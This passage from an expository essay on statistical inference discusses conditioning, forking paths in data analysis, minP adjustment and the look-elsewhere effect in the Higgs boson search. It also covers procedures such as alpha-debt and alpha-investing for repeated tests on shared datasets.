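| False positive rate overall | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of detecting the effect, overall | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The unconditional test detects more because it allows fewer false positives with the precise instrument, which loses little power as a result, and more with the poor one, which gains more power. But if a researcher gets a reading of 1.5 s with the poor instrument, the ordinary P-value is 0.067, and the result is significant by the unconditional test only because the coin might have landed the other way and given the researcher a better instrument. Cox thinks this is irrelevant to someone who knows which instrument was used.

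The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut* (2025), jokes about a statistician who tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. The statistician gets the bad scale but claims to be right 75 per cent of the time. In a more serious version, the two instruments have standard deviations of 1 and 1,000. A reading of 2 has a one-sided P-value of 0.023 if it came from the first instrument and 0.499 if it came from the second. The average of these P-values is 0.26, which does not describe a reading from either instrument.

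Mayo is a frequentist, which means that she judges methods by how often they would go wrong over repetitions, and so was Cox. One might expect frequentists to insist on the unconditional test because it has the better record over the whole series. Many of them condition on the instrument instead, for reasons that their own approach allows:

- The coin toss carries no information about the value being measured. Cox's rule is that the imagined repetitions should resemble the actual study in every respect that does not help to distinguish between possible values.
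- Conditioning does not give up control of errors. If the false positive rate is 0.05 with each instrument, it is also 0.05 overall. The price is some loss of power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect.
- The purpose of a scientific test is usually to learn from a particular measurement. Mayo cites the statistician Erich Lehmann, who thought that average performance could be the right standard for a factory inspecting batch after batch of goods, but that conditioning should take precedence in science.

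Cox's rule lets the statistician ignore the instrument that the researcher did not use, but it does not settle the coin example. Under the plan to stop at the third tail, the number of tosses carries information about the coin, because a coin that favours heads tends to need more tosses to reach the third tail. If the statistician considered only repetitions with 12 tosses, every one would have 9 heads and 3 tails, and there would be nothing left to calculate. Similarly, the number of voltmeter readings that reach the limit depends on the true average, so the statistician cannot use the rule to set aside the repetitions in which some readings reach it.

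Berger and Wolpert doubt that there is a good place to stop once one has begun to condition. They imagine an instrument that measures a fraction exactly, except that it sometimes shows zero by mistake, with a probability equal to the fraction itself. If the true value is 0.3, a policy of believing the instrument is right 70 per cent of the time. Yet anyone who sees a reading of 0.3 knows that it is correct, because all the mistakes are zeros. It would be natural to consider only repetitions with a reading above zero, but the chance of such a reading depends on the true value, so Cox's rule gives no permission to do it. (Birnbaum argued that accepting even Cox's conditioning, together with another common principle, commits one to ignoring unobserved results altogether. Mayo disputes his proof.)

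### One analysis and the others that were possible

In these examples the researcher's test was fixed, and only the possible results were in question. In practice, the choice of test often depends on the data. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this can create a multiple-comparisons problem even if the researcher runs only one analysis.

They imagine a study in which Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test, with the questions set in the context of either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that context affects performance, with Democrats doing better on the health care questions and Republicans on the military ones. Many different results would fit this hypothesis. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to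 context. The difference between the sexes might also be significant even if the effect is not significant in either. The study also records party identification on a seven-point scale, so the researcher has to decide who counts as a Democrat and what to do with independents.

A researcher who looks at the data, sees a pattern among men and tests it has run only one test, without searching through dozens of P-values. But if the pattern had appeared among women, the researcher would have tested women instead, so if the study were repeated many times, either test could produce a false positive.

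The size of the problem depends on the number of routes and how closely they are related. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, there are no real effects, and the researcher always tests whichever of the following looks most striking:

| Analyses the researcher would choose from | False positive rate at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Everyone together, whatever the data | 0.05 |
| Men only or women only | 0.0975 |
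| Everyone, men only, women only, or the difference between men and women | 0.13 |

These rates are the same as if the researcher had run every test in the row and reported the smallest P-value. The last rate would be 0.185 if the four tests were independent, but they share respondents. Some choices made after seeing the data don't raise the rate. If the researcher chose between men and women by checking which group had fewer missing answers, and the missing answers were unrelated to the scores, the rate would still be 0.05.

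In the comments on Gelman's blog post *In one of life’s horrible ironies*, a reader objected that a comparison cannot confound the results until someone has made it. Another replied that even if the first P-value a researcher calculates is below 0.05, it can be invalid if the data influenced which P-value to calculate. A third suggested counting every comparison the researcher looked at. In that reader's example, researchers find nothing in a trial of three doses, so they break the results down by sex and test the most promising contrast. Three doses and two sexes make six groups, which can be paired in 15 ways. If they had planned three tests, adding these 15 comparisons would make 18, and the Bonferroni threshold for the new test would be 0.05/18, or about 0.0028.

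The first reader's objection has some merit, because the criticism relies on a guess about what the researchers would have done. Gelman and Loken admit that this may seem unfair, but they think using a P-value makes such guesses unavoidable, because the P-value itself depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

Researchers can reply that they would have run the same analysis on any data. Gelman and Loken find this hard to believe when nobody wrote the analysis down beforehand, and they compare two papers published in the same psychology journal in 2013. One reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, which it defined as days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle and compared with all other days. The other was about fertility and voting, and compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Both found significant results. The first team said that its choice of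 days was standard practice, but if many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, the team could have left those days out and cited the same literature as the second paper did. This doesn't prove that the team would have done so, but it shows that the theory and the customs of the field left the choice open.

A researcher might also accept that other data would have led to another analysis, and say that a paper should report its findings. Gelman and Loken sympathize, but point out that the researcher can then no longer claim that such a result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time by chance. To keep that claim, the researcher can preregister the analysis by publicly recording it before seeing the data, so that outsiders don't have to guess what the researcher would have done.

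### Correcting for the analyses on a list

Preregistration is difficult when there are several reasonable ways to prepare the data and no good reason to prefer one. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating all the analyses as one family of tests. The researcher may run them all and report the smallest P-value, but has to compare it with the smallest P-values that chance would produce from the same analyses.

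Their example uses records of 3,163 operations on neurosurgical patients to ask whether the level of oxygen in the blood during surgery is related to complications afterwards. The researchers had two ways to handle missing values, two models for estimating oxygen levels between measurements, two ways to set up each model, two ways to average the results, and three ways to code oxygen and test it. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 analyses. The adjustment then works as follows:

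1. Run all 48 analyses and note the smallest P-value.
2. Shuffle the complications at random among the patients, which breaks any link with oxygen but leaves the rest of the data as they were.
3. Run all 48 analyses on the shuffled data and note the smallest P-value again.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times (Mandl and colleagues use 1,000).
5. The adjusted P-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest P-value is no larger than the original one.

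An earlier dispute about breakfast cereal shows how much difference this can make. One group of researchers tested many foods and reported that women who ate cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys, with a P-value of 0.0034. Another group shuffled the babies' sexes and found that a P-value this small would turn up for at least one food about 28 per cent of the time, giving an adjusted P-value of 0.28.

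To check the error rates, Mandl and colleagues created datasets in which oxygen had no relation to complications. Without any correction, at least one of the 48 analyses was significant in about 70 per cent of datasets with 100 patients and 76 per cent of those with 3,000. With the minP adjustment, the rate stayed at about 5 per cent. A Bonferroni correction also prevents the excess false positives, but its threshold of about 0.001 is stricter than necessary because the analyses are closely related. The minP adjustment accounts for this by running all 48 analyses on the same shuffled data.

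The guarantee covers only the case where every null hypothesis in the family is true. Mandl and colleagues consider this enough, because the 48 analyses are versions of one question, and if some of them pick up a real effect, reporting the wrong version is not a serious mistake. Shuffling is also harder when the analysis has to allow for other factors. If age affects complications, shuffling the complications breaks their link with age as well as with oxygen, which is more than the null hypothesis requires.

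The adjustment can deal with Gelman and Loken's problem if the list contains every analysis that the researcher might have chosen. No test picked from the list can have a smaller P-value than the smallest on it, so that test can safely be judged by the same standard. But the computer can only rerun analyses that somebody has written down. In the mathematics example, a researcher who listed only the tests for men and for women would need a P-value of about 0.025. If the same researcher would have tested everyone together, or the difference between the sexes, had the data been different, the false positive rate would be about 0.07 instead of 0.05. Two groups that report the same analysis of the same data can therefore get different adjusted P-values because one of them thought of more alternatives. The group with the shorter list will usually get the smaller P-value, whether it had a firm plan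 or forgot what else it might have done.

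## A case from physics: the Higgs signal of December 2011

In December 2011, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced a possible sign of the Higgs boson. For the next seven months, physicists who accepted the same measurements disagreed about how strong the sign was. They differed over how many other places to count where a similar sign could have appeared by chance.

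In 2011, the Higgs boson was the only particle in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, that nobody had observed. The theory did not fix its mass, so physicists had to search a wide range of masses, measured in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A proton has a mass of about 1 GeV. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, recorded what came out when protons collided. A Higgs boson decays too quickly to leave a track, and any single collision that might have produced one also has other possible explanations, as Dawid notes in *Higgs Discovery and the Look Elsewhere Effect*. Physicists therefore count collisions of a suitable kind and look for an excess over the number expected from the known particles. The null hypothesis is that only the known particles exist, and the P-value is the probability that they would produce at least as large an excess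 by chance.

### The 5-sigma convention

Particle physicists usually convert a P-value into a number of standard deviations, or sigma. The P-value is the fraction of a bell curve's area that lies more than that many standard deviations above the average. A P-value of 0.05 is about 1.6 sigma. By convention, physicists require at least 5 sigma to claim a discovery, which is a P-value of about 1 in 3.5 million.

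*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the argument for this threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. The last column of the table shows how many of these would reach each level if none were real.

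| Significance | P-value | About 1 in | Chance bumps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 0.023 | 44 | 2,300 |
| 3 sigma | 0.0013 | 740 | 135 |
| 4 sigma | 0.00003 | 32,000 | 3 |
| 5 sigma | 0.0000003 | 3.5 million | 0.03 (one in 35 years) |

Chance alone could therefore explain the many claimed particles that had failed to reappear, and Rosenfeld advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". Judging bumps by eye made false claims even more likely. In his Nobel lecture, Luis Alvarez described a computer program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

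### A signal here or a signal anywhere

Lyons (2014), in *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics*, describes running into a colleague on the London Underground after a long time. The meeting seemed a big coincidence, but Lyons had many former colleagues and could have met any of them on any day, so the chance of any such meeting was much larger than the chance of that particular one.

The local P-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an excess at least as significant as the observed one at the same mass. The global P-value is the probability of an excess that significant anywhere in the search. Physicists call the loss of significance from local to global the look-elsewhere effect, and the ratio of the global to the local P-value the trial factor. If a signal could appear in 100 separate places, a local P-value of 0.0000003 becomes a global one of about 0.00003.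 This is a Bonferroni correction that multiplies the P-value instead of dividing alpha.

Since mass is continuous, it is not obvious how many separate places there are. The CMS physicists tested 183 masses between 110 and 600 GeV, but a chance excess at one mass tends to show up at its neighbours too. A direct method is to simulate the search many times without a new particle and note the largest excess each time. For a 5-sigma result, this takes around ten million simulations. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, proposed a shortcut that is now standard:

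1. Simulate about 100 searches without a new particle, and calculate for each how strongly the data favour a signal at every mass.
2. Plot the result as a curve against mass, and count how often the curve rises through some low level. In their example, this happens 4.34 times per search on average.
3. Use a known formula to work out how often the curve would rise through the much higher level of the observed excess.
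4. Add this number to the local P-value. The sum is an upper limit on the global P-value, and a very close one for large excesses.

In their example, the trial factor is about 22 for a 3-sigma excess and 36 for a 5-sigma excess. It grows with the size of the excess because the search both chooses among separate regions and adjusts the mass within each region to best fit the fluctuation.

### The December data

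Dawid puts the combined significance of the December data from both detectors at close to 4 sigma, which corresponds to a local P-value of about 0.00003. The 4 sigma is approximate because it is hard to combine different experiments and the two detectors' excesses were not at exactly the same mass. On a conservative estimate, the LHC could have detected a Higgs-like particle in about 80 energy bins. Multiplying the local P-value by 80 gives a global P-value of about 0.0025, or 2.8 sigma.

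Each collaboration also analysed its own 2011 data and published global results for two mass ranges. The table uses figures from the ATLAS Collaboration's *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012) and the CMS Collaboration's *Combined results of searches for the standard model Higgs boson* (2012).

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Mass at the largest excess | 126 GeV | 124 GeV |
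| Local P-value | 0.0002 (3.5 sigma) | 0.001 (3.1 sigma) |
| Global P-value, 110–600 GeV | 0.014 (2.2 sigma) | 0.067 (1.5 sigma) |
| Global P-value, narrower range | 0.006 (2.5 sigma), 114–146 GeV | 0.018 (2.1 sigma), 110–145 GeV |

At an alpha of 0.05, the CMS excess would be significant over the narrower range but not over the full one. (A Bonferroni correction for all 183 masses would give a P-value of about 0.18, far above 0.067, because tests at neighbouring masses are so closely related.)

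### Which energies to count

Dawid describes two camps, the "experimentalist" and the "theoretician's", though people in either job could belong to either.

The experimentalist position was to count all 80 bins, on the grounds that a test for a new particle should not rely on the theory it is meant to test. In each imagined repetition, the LHC runs the whole search in a world without new particles, and a chance excess at any of the 80 energies is a false alarm. Some commentators added that several earlier 4-sigma effects had turned out to be fluctuations.

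On the theoretician's position, theory and earlier results had already narrowed the search. Earlier experiments had ruled out a Higgs boson lighter than 115 GeV. A heavy one would have slightly affected other processes, and Dawid says that the absence of such effects set an upper limit of 141 GeV. An excess at 300 GeV would therefore have been a puzzle, but not a candidate for the Higgs. Theoreticians could imagine the same runs of the LHC, but they counted a run as a false alarm about the Higgs only if the excess fell in one of the 26 bins between 115 and 141 GeV.

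The table applies Dawid's method to four windows, with bins 1 GeV wide inside the narrower ones.

| Energies counted | Bins | Global P-value | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere the LHC could have seen such a particle | 80 | 0.0025 | 2.8 sigma |
| 115–158 GeV | 43 | 0.0014 | 3.0 sigma |
| 115–141 GeV | 26 | 0.0008 | 3.1 sigma |
| 115–127 GeV | 12 | 0.0004 | 3.4 sigma |

The second window is included because the CMS Collaboration gives the indirect upper limit as 158 GeV, not 141 GeV. That difference alone lowers the result from slightly above 3 sigma to almost exactly 3 sigma, the level at which physicists start to speak of "evidence".

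A physicist could use the 26-bin window without being confident that the Higgs boson existed, as long as they thought it much more likely than any other unknown particle that could have caused the excess. The 12-bin window required more confidence, because its upper limit of 127 GeV came from the same LHC data as the signal. If the excess had been at 135 GeV, those data would not have ruled out 135 GeV. Dawid thinks only someone who already believes in the Higgs boson can use this limit. Someone 90 per cent sure of it would count about 14 bins, an average of 12 and 26 weighted by their confidence. ATLAS's range of 114–146 GeV has a milder form of the same problem, because its upper end came partly from an earlier LHC analysis that used some of the 2011 data.

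The experimentalist can object that the argument begs the question. Dawid replies that assigning a hypothesis some probability before testing it is not a fallacy. The argument's real weakness is that it cannot persuade anyone who already doubts that the Higgs boson exists.

Dawid also gives two invented cases that support opposite conclusions. In one, a theory predicts a particle in a certain range and rules out any in another range 100 times as wide. Physicists search 100 bins in the narrow range, find a 5-sigma signal and announce a discovery. Later they search 10,000 bins in the wide range and find nothing, as the theory predicted. If they count every bin, the chance of a 5-sigma fluctuation somewhere is about 0.003, and they may have to withdraw the discovery because another prediction came true. This seems absurd, which suggests that theory should be allowed to limit which bins are counted.

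In the other case, physicists search both ranges at once without any theory and find the same 5-sigma signal in the small one. Somebody then invents a theory that allows a particle only there. Reducing the count to 100 bins would be just as absurd, since a signal elsewhere would have led to a different theory. Dawid concludes that physicists can use a theory to narrow the search if they had good reason to trust it before they saw the data, as they did with the Higgs boson, but not if they made it to fit the data. Group B was in a similar position when it chose v3 after reading A's paper.

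### What July 2012 showed

In July 2012, CERN announced the discovery of a new particle. *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model* (2012) reports a local significance of 5.9 sigma for ATLAS. The global significance was 5.1 sigma over the range from 110 to 600 GeV and 5.3 sigma from 110 to 150 GeV, so the choice of range no longer changed the conclusion. In ATLAS's three most important types of decay, the 2012 data alone reached 4.9 sigma at 126.5 GeV. The December result had already indicated roughly where to look. Junk and Lyons (2021) point out in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that there is little or no look-elsewhere effect when physicists try to replicate a signal at a stated position.

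The particle's existence does not show that the theoretician's camp had reasoned better in December. Its members had been right to expect the particle, but the experimentalists had advised caution rather than disbelief, and a global P-value of 0.0025 is no reason to expect a signal to vanish. The camps disagreed about how often chance would produce such an excess if there were no particle, and one search for a particle that does exist cannot settle that.

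The evidence from 2011 had also weakened in the meantime. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) reports that when the ATLAS physicists completed their analysis of that year's data, the local significance of the excess fell from 3.5 to 2.9 sigma, and the global P-value over the full range rose from 0.014 to about 0.15. In *Searches for the Standard Model Scalar Boson at CMS*, Pieri (2012) presents an updated CMS result of 2.8 sigma locally and only 0.8 sigma over the full range, though still 2.1 sigma between 110 and 145 GeV. Without the new data, physicists might have taken the decline as a sign that the excess was a fluctuation, even though the particle was real.

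### How much counts as elsewhere

The argument over 80 or 26 bins was about a single search, but laboratories run many. Grosso and colleagues consider how four people might view the same excess. A graduate student counts the masses scanned in one analysis. The convener of a search programme counts every analysis in the programme. The experiment's spokesperson counts everything the collaboration does, and the laboratory's director-general could count all the experiments there. The table assigns each person an invented number of independent places where an excess could appear, and shows the probability of at least one arising by chance.

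| Person and scope | Places | At least one 3-sigma excess | At least one 5-sigma excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: one analysis | 20 | 0.027 | 0.000006 |
| Convener: 20 analyses | 400 | 0.42 | 0.0001 |
| Spokesperson: 200 analyses | 4,000 | Over 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Director-general: four such experiments | 16,000 | Almost 1 | 0.005 |

The spokesperson should therefore expect chance alone to produce a 3-sigma excess like the one that excites the student. Even the director-general is unlikely to see a 5-sigma excess by chance. In practice, nobody calculates a correction for a whole laboratory. Physicists report a global P-value for the range of their own search, which is well defined and reproducible, and rely on the 5-sigma threshold to account for the other searches. Grosso and colleagues insist that anyone who quotes a global P-value should say what they counted as "elsewhere". Otherwise,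 readers cannot tell whether the correction is wide enough for their own purposes.

Even for a single search, the range of masses to count is debatable. An earlier CERN collider, LEP, had ruled out a Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV, though only at the 95 per cent level. Starting the LHC search at that mass would reduce the trial factor. Grosso and colleagues prefer to count the lower masses too, because they think most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. Like Gelman and Loken, they reason from what researchers would have done with other data. The same reasoning counts against a window of 26 bins if physicists would have announced an excess at 300 GeV as some other new particle.

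Some searches are deliberately broad. Physicists working on CDF, a detector at the Tevatron collider in the United States, sorted collisions into 399 final states, according to which particles came out, and scanned 5,036 mass distributions for bumps. Suppose the distributions were independent and each bump's P-value already allowed for the other places in its own distribution. There would then be a 99 per cent chance of at least one P-value of 0.001 or less, even without new particles. The physicists therefore simulated the whole search many times with known particles only, and counted how often the most significant bump in a simulation was at least as significant as the one in the real data. Mandl and colleagues' minP adjustment works on the same principle, but it shuffles the real data, whereas the CDF method requires an accurate simulation of the known particles.

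Measuring more things does not always require correcting for more tests. The Standard Model specifies how often a Higgs boson of a given mass should decay into two photons, four leptons (particles such as electrons) and so on. Physicists could therefore combine these decays into one test at each mass, with no correction for the number of decays. They would have needed that correction if the rates had been unknown and they had tested each decay separately.

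They also make no correction when they rule masses out. The hypothesis under test is then that a Higgs boson exists at a particular mass. It can have only one mass, so at most one of these hypotheses can be wrongly rejected, however many masses the search covers. But the chance of a mistake can still grow when there are two groups. If ATLAS and CMS each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly excluding the true mass, and a reader accepts an exclusion by either, the chance of a mistake is 9.75 per cent. Junk and Lyons warn against overlaying the two sets of exclusions and recommend a joint analysis instead.

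Time provides further chances for a fluctuation, because physicists look again as data accumulate. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect. They expect it to be modest at a threshold of 5 sigma, particularly as collaborations analyse their data in a few large batches. (E-values would avoid it altogether.)

### An error rate or a standard of evidence

Some of Junk and Lyons's reasons for requiring 5 sigma are about avoiding errors. A false discovery would embarrass a collaboration with thousands of members, and effects of 3 or 4 sigma have often failed to reappear in larger datasets. Competing collaborations also need to agree on a threshold in advance, or the credit for discoveries will go to those with the lowest standards. Neyman and Pearson would have recognised these as reasons for choosing a small alpha.

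Other reasons depend on treating the P-value as a measure of evidence. Junk and Lyons quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and they would want much more than 5 sigma before announcing that energy is not conserved. If the threshold depends on how believable a claim is, its purpose is not only to limit how often physicists are wrong when the null hypothesis is true. The usual terms also suggest a scale of evidence, since a 3 sigma result is called "evidence" and a 5 sigma result is called a "discovery".

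Fowlie (2021) replied that Junk and Lyons had ignored an obvious problem: searches for new physics regularly turn up anomalies that lead to a great deal of research and then disappear with more data. In December 2015, for example, ATLAS and CMS both reported an excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, which was gone by the following summer. Whether such anomalies count against the 5-sigma rule depends on what the rule is for.

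If the 5-sigma rule is meant to control errors, it worked in the 750 GeV case, because neither collaboration claimed a discovery. But under that interpretation, a 4-sigma excess is just a result that fell short of the threshold, and the rule can't be used to decide whether to spend a year developing theories about it. Physicists who do spend that year are treating the excess as evidence, and the number of anomalies that vanish suggests that they often overrate it. Both approaches were also present in December 2011. CERN's official announcement followed the 5-sigma rule, while the physicists who already felt fairly sure treated the P-value as evidence and combined it with their beliefs about the Higgs boson.

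Proposals for reform also differ on this point. Lyons argued in 2014 that a single threshold for all searches was unreasonable, and that a surprising claim should need a higher significance than an expected one. Grosso and colleagues, including Lyons, now propose applying the discovery threshold to the global significance of each analysis. Physicists currently apply it to the local significance, and where the trial factor is several hundred, 5 sigma locally can mean less than 4 sigma globally. With a global threshold of 5 sigma, ATLAS could still have claimed a discovery in July 2012, but CMS, which had 5.0 sigma locally, could not have.

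## The view that errors must be controlled across everyone who tests the data

Physicists who defend the 5-sigma rule as a way to avoid false discoveries follow Neyman and Pearson, who judged a test by how rarely it would mislead researchers in the long run. On this view, the only use of B's P-value of 0.04 for v3 is to apply a rule, and the rule is good if it rarely produces false positives.

B will run this test only once, but it can still belong to a long run of tests. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, describes a sequence he calls "human experience", in which different people test different hypotheses about astronomy, road traffic, the weather and so on, each with their own alpha. Among the tests of true null hypotheses, the share of false positives will be close to the average alpha. Neyman was tired of hearing from scientists that an error rate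 has a meaning only if somebody tests the same hypothesis repeatedly.

This long run already includes everyone's tests, but it does not require researchers to correct for each other's. If A, B and all other researchers use a threshold of 0.05, they will reject about 5 per cent of true null hypotheses, as intended. A stricter threshold needs further justification, and there are two possible arguments for it.

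One argument for this view is that false positives accumulate as more groups test the data. If 100 groups each test one true null hypothesis on a dataset at the 0.05 level, they will get five false positives on average. Groups are also more likely to publish significant results, so a reader may see those five and few of the other 95.

Groups with the same data can also make the same mistakes. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error*, show how much this can increase the variance in the number of false positives. With 100 independent tests, the variance is 4.75, and there will usually be between one and nine false positives. If the tests are so alike that they always agree, the variance is 475, and there are either no false positives or 100. The average is still five, but the number of false positives in a long series of tests on one dataset may be far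 from that.

Error control also depends on whose errors matter. In an example from Neyman, researchers give a chemical to mice to find out whether it causes cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid condemning a harmless product, so its null hypothesis is that the chemical is harmless. A customer's null hypothesis is that it causes cancer. If the experiment is too small to reject either hypothesis, the manufacturer keeps selling the chemical and the customer keeps avoiding it, even though both are using the same data. Similarly, B may care only about its own error rate, while someone who relies on everything published about a dataset wants a limit on the errors of all the groups together.

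### Families that last for years

The main argument for such a limit, made by Thompson and colleagues, is that tests which would form a single family if one person ran them all at once still form one when different groups run them years apart.

This argument is hard to reject for anyone who thinks a lone researcher should correct for multiple tests, but it has no force against those who, like Rubin, think separate claims need no correction.

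Thompson and colleagues also give a reason to expect large families of tests. On a strict definition, a test is confirmatory only if the researcher registered it before seeing the data, and all other tests are exploratory. Since researchers often release a dataset along with the first paper about it, nearly all later analyses would count as exploratory and fall into one family. Researchers who prefer a looser definition should still explain how their question differs from the earlier ones.

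They suggest a "preregistration grace period" as one way to keep more families small. The owners of a dataset would first publish only a description of it, and other groups could register hypotheses before the data came out. If A and B had both registered their hypotheses this way, each could have had a family of one.

### Three ways to share out a threshold

The first group to use a dataset cannot apply an ordinary Bonferroni correction, because it does not know how many tests will follow. Thompson and colleagues compare three procedures that set a threshold for each test as it arrives.

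"Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets" proposes a correction called alpha-debt, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests run so far, including the current one. The threshold is 0.05 for the first test, 0.025 for the second and 0.0167 for the third. Earlier results are not reassessed as more tests are run, even though their thresholds are then too lenient for the total number of tests, and this leniency is the debt. The familywise error rate can be as high as the sum of the thresholds, which is 0.075 after two tests, 0.146 after ten and 0.26 after 100. Each new test adds to the sum, but by less than the one before.

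Alpha-spending starts with a total of 0.05, and each test uses up an amount equal to its threshold. Thompson and colleagues set each threshold at half of what is left, so the thresholds are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. However many tests there are, the thresholds add up to less than 0.05, so the familywise error rate also stays below 0.05.

With alpha-investing, significant results refill the pool. In the version that Thompson and colleagues use, it works as follows:

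1. Start with a pool of 0.05 and use half of it, 0.025, as the first threshold.
2. If the result is not significant, subtract alpha/(1 − alpha), where alpha is the threshold just used. That is 0.0256 here, which leaves 0.0244 and makes the next threshold 0.0122.
3. If the result is significant, add 0.05 instead. The pool is then 0.10, and the next threshold is 0.05.
4. Continue in the same way, always using half of the current pool.

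It may seem odd that a significant result, which could be a false positive, should make the next test easier to pass. The reason is that alpha-investing limits false positives in proportion to discoveries. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, give the quantity it controls as the expected number of false positives, divided by the expected number of significant results plus a constant, usually 0.95. This ratio stays at or below 0.05, so every 20 significant results make room for one more false positive. If every null hypothesis is true, all significant results are false positives. Their expected number x then satisfies x ≤ 0.05(x + 0.95), which means that x is at most 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive cannot be larger than x, so in this case the familywise error rate is also at most 0.05. (With this constant the pool should start at 0.0475 instead of 0.05,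 which makes little difference.)

| Test | Alpha-debt | Alpha-spending | Alpha-investing, nothing significant so far | Alpha-investing, only the first test significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0122 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.0167 | 0.0063 | 0.0060 | 0.0237 |
| Tenth | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

### Effects on false and true positives

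To compare the procedures, Thompson and colleagues simulated a dataset with one outcome and 100 other variables, none related to it. They tested the 100 correlations one after another and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Without correction across tests, almost every run produced at least one false positive. Alpha-spending and alpha-investing kept the familywise error rate below 0.05. Under alpha-debt, the rate rose above 0.05 as the tests accumulated, as the sum of the thresholds would suggest, but far more slowly than without correction.

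They then added between one and ten real effects and varied how early in the sequence these tended to come. All three procedures found more of the real effects when these came early. Alpha-debt found the most, doing about as well as a Bonferroni correction for all 100 tests when the real effects came late and better when they came early. The other two missed more of the late ones, because half of a shrinking pool soon becomes very small. But only alpha-investing kept the share of false positives among the significant results close to 0.05 whatever the number of real effects.

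Thompson and colleagues also tried the procedures on real data from the Human Connectome Project, a widely shared collection of brain scans. They tested whether each of 182 measures of behaviour was related to the thickness of the brain's cortex in each of 68 places, making 12,376 tests. They treated each behaviour as a separate study that corrected for its own 68 tests, and compared different procedures for correcting across the studies. The table gives the average number of significant results when the studies came in random order, and when those with the strongest results tended to come first.

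| Correction across the 182 studies | Random order | Strongest results tend to come first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 44 |
| Alpha-debt | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Alpha-spending | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Alpha-investing | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| All 12,376 tests corrected together | 2 | 2 |

If 182 groups had each studied one behaviour, they could have published 44 findings, whereas a single group studying all 182 would have published two. We can't tell how many of the other 42 are false, because nobody knows which relationships are real. Thompson and colleagues treat the single group's two findings as the standard, so they suspect most of the rest. Their simulation is better evidence about errors because they knew which effects existed in it.

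### Who tested first

With A's P-value of 0.001 for v2 and B's 0.04 for v3, the order of the tests can decide the verdict. The 0.001 is significant under all three procedures whether it comes first or second. The 0.04 is not so lucky:

| Procedure | 0.04 tested first | 0.04 tested second | Chance of at least one false positive if both null hypotheses are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-debt | Significant (threshold 0.05) | Not significant (0.025) | 0.074 |
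| Alpha-spending | Not significant (0.025) | Not significant (0.0125) | 0.037 |
| Alpha-investing | Not significant (0.025) | Significant (0.05) | 0.037 |

(The last column assumes independent tests.)

Under alpha-debt, B has a finding if it finishes before A but not if it finishes after. Under alpha-investing the reverse is true, because A's success gives B a less strict threshold.

This is awkward for a view that starts from the claim that a delay cannot matter. There is strictly no contradiction, because the argument was that a delay cannot move a test into another family, and here the family is the same in either order. But Thompson and colleagues were troubled that the verdict on v3 in the original example depended on who ran the tests, and under two of their three procedures it now depends on when the tests were run. If A and B downloaded the data on the same day and finished in the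 same week, someone would have to check the time stamps to establish which tests came first.

Someone who cares only about error rates can accept this, because the rates in the last column are the same whichever group goes first. Anyone who also reads the 0.04 as a sign of how strong the evidence is against the null hypothesis will find it much harder to accept.

A reviewer of the paper suggested giving a whole batch of early tests the same threshold, so that nobody would need to rush. Thompson and colleagues worked out an example in which the first ten tests each have a threshold of 0.0025 and the next ten each have a threshold of about 0.0013. The order of tests within a batch then makes no difference, but B's p-value of 0.04 is not significant in any position.

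### Tests that nobody recorded

All three procedures need a record of earlier tests, and most public datasets have none. Besides the nearly 15,000 NHANES publications, Lazic counts over 2,000 that use data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. Even if each of the 2,000 contained only one test, the threshold for the next test would be about 0.000025 under alpha-debt. Under alpha-spending, if each test used half the remaining pool, it would have some 600 zeros after the decimal point. Both datasets have also grown over the years, so it isn't clear that the papers all tested the same data. New papers continue to appear. A simple search by Suchak and colleagues found 4,926 NHANES papers from 2023 and 7,876 from 2024.

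The number of published papers is only a rough guide to how many tests have been run, because many tests are never published. Thompson and colleagues reply that researchers could estimate the number of unpublished tests, and that correcting for too few tests still prevents more false positives than correcting for none. This is a good defence of alpha-debt, which requires only the number of earlier tests, but alpha-spending requires the threshold used in each one, and alpha-investing requires each result as well.

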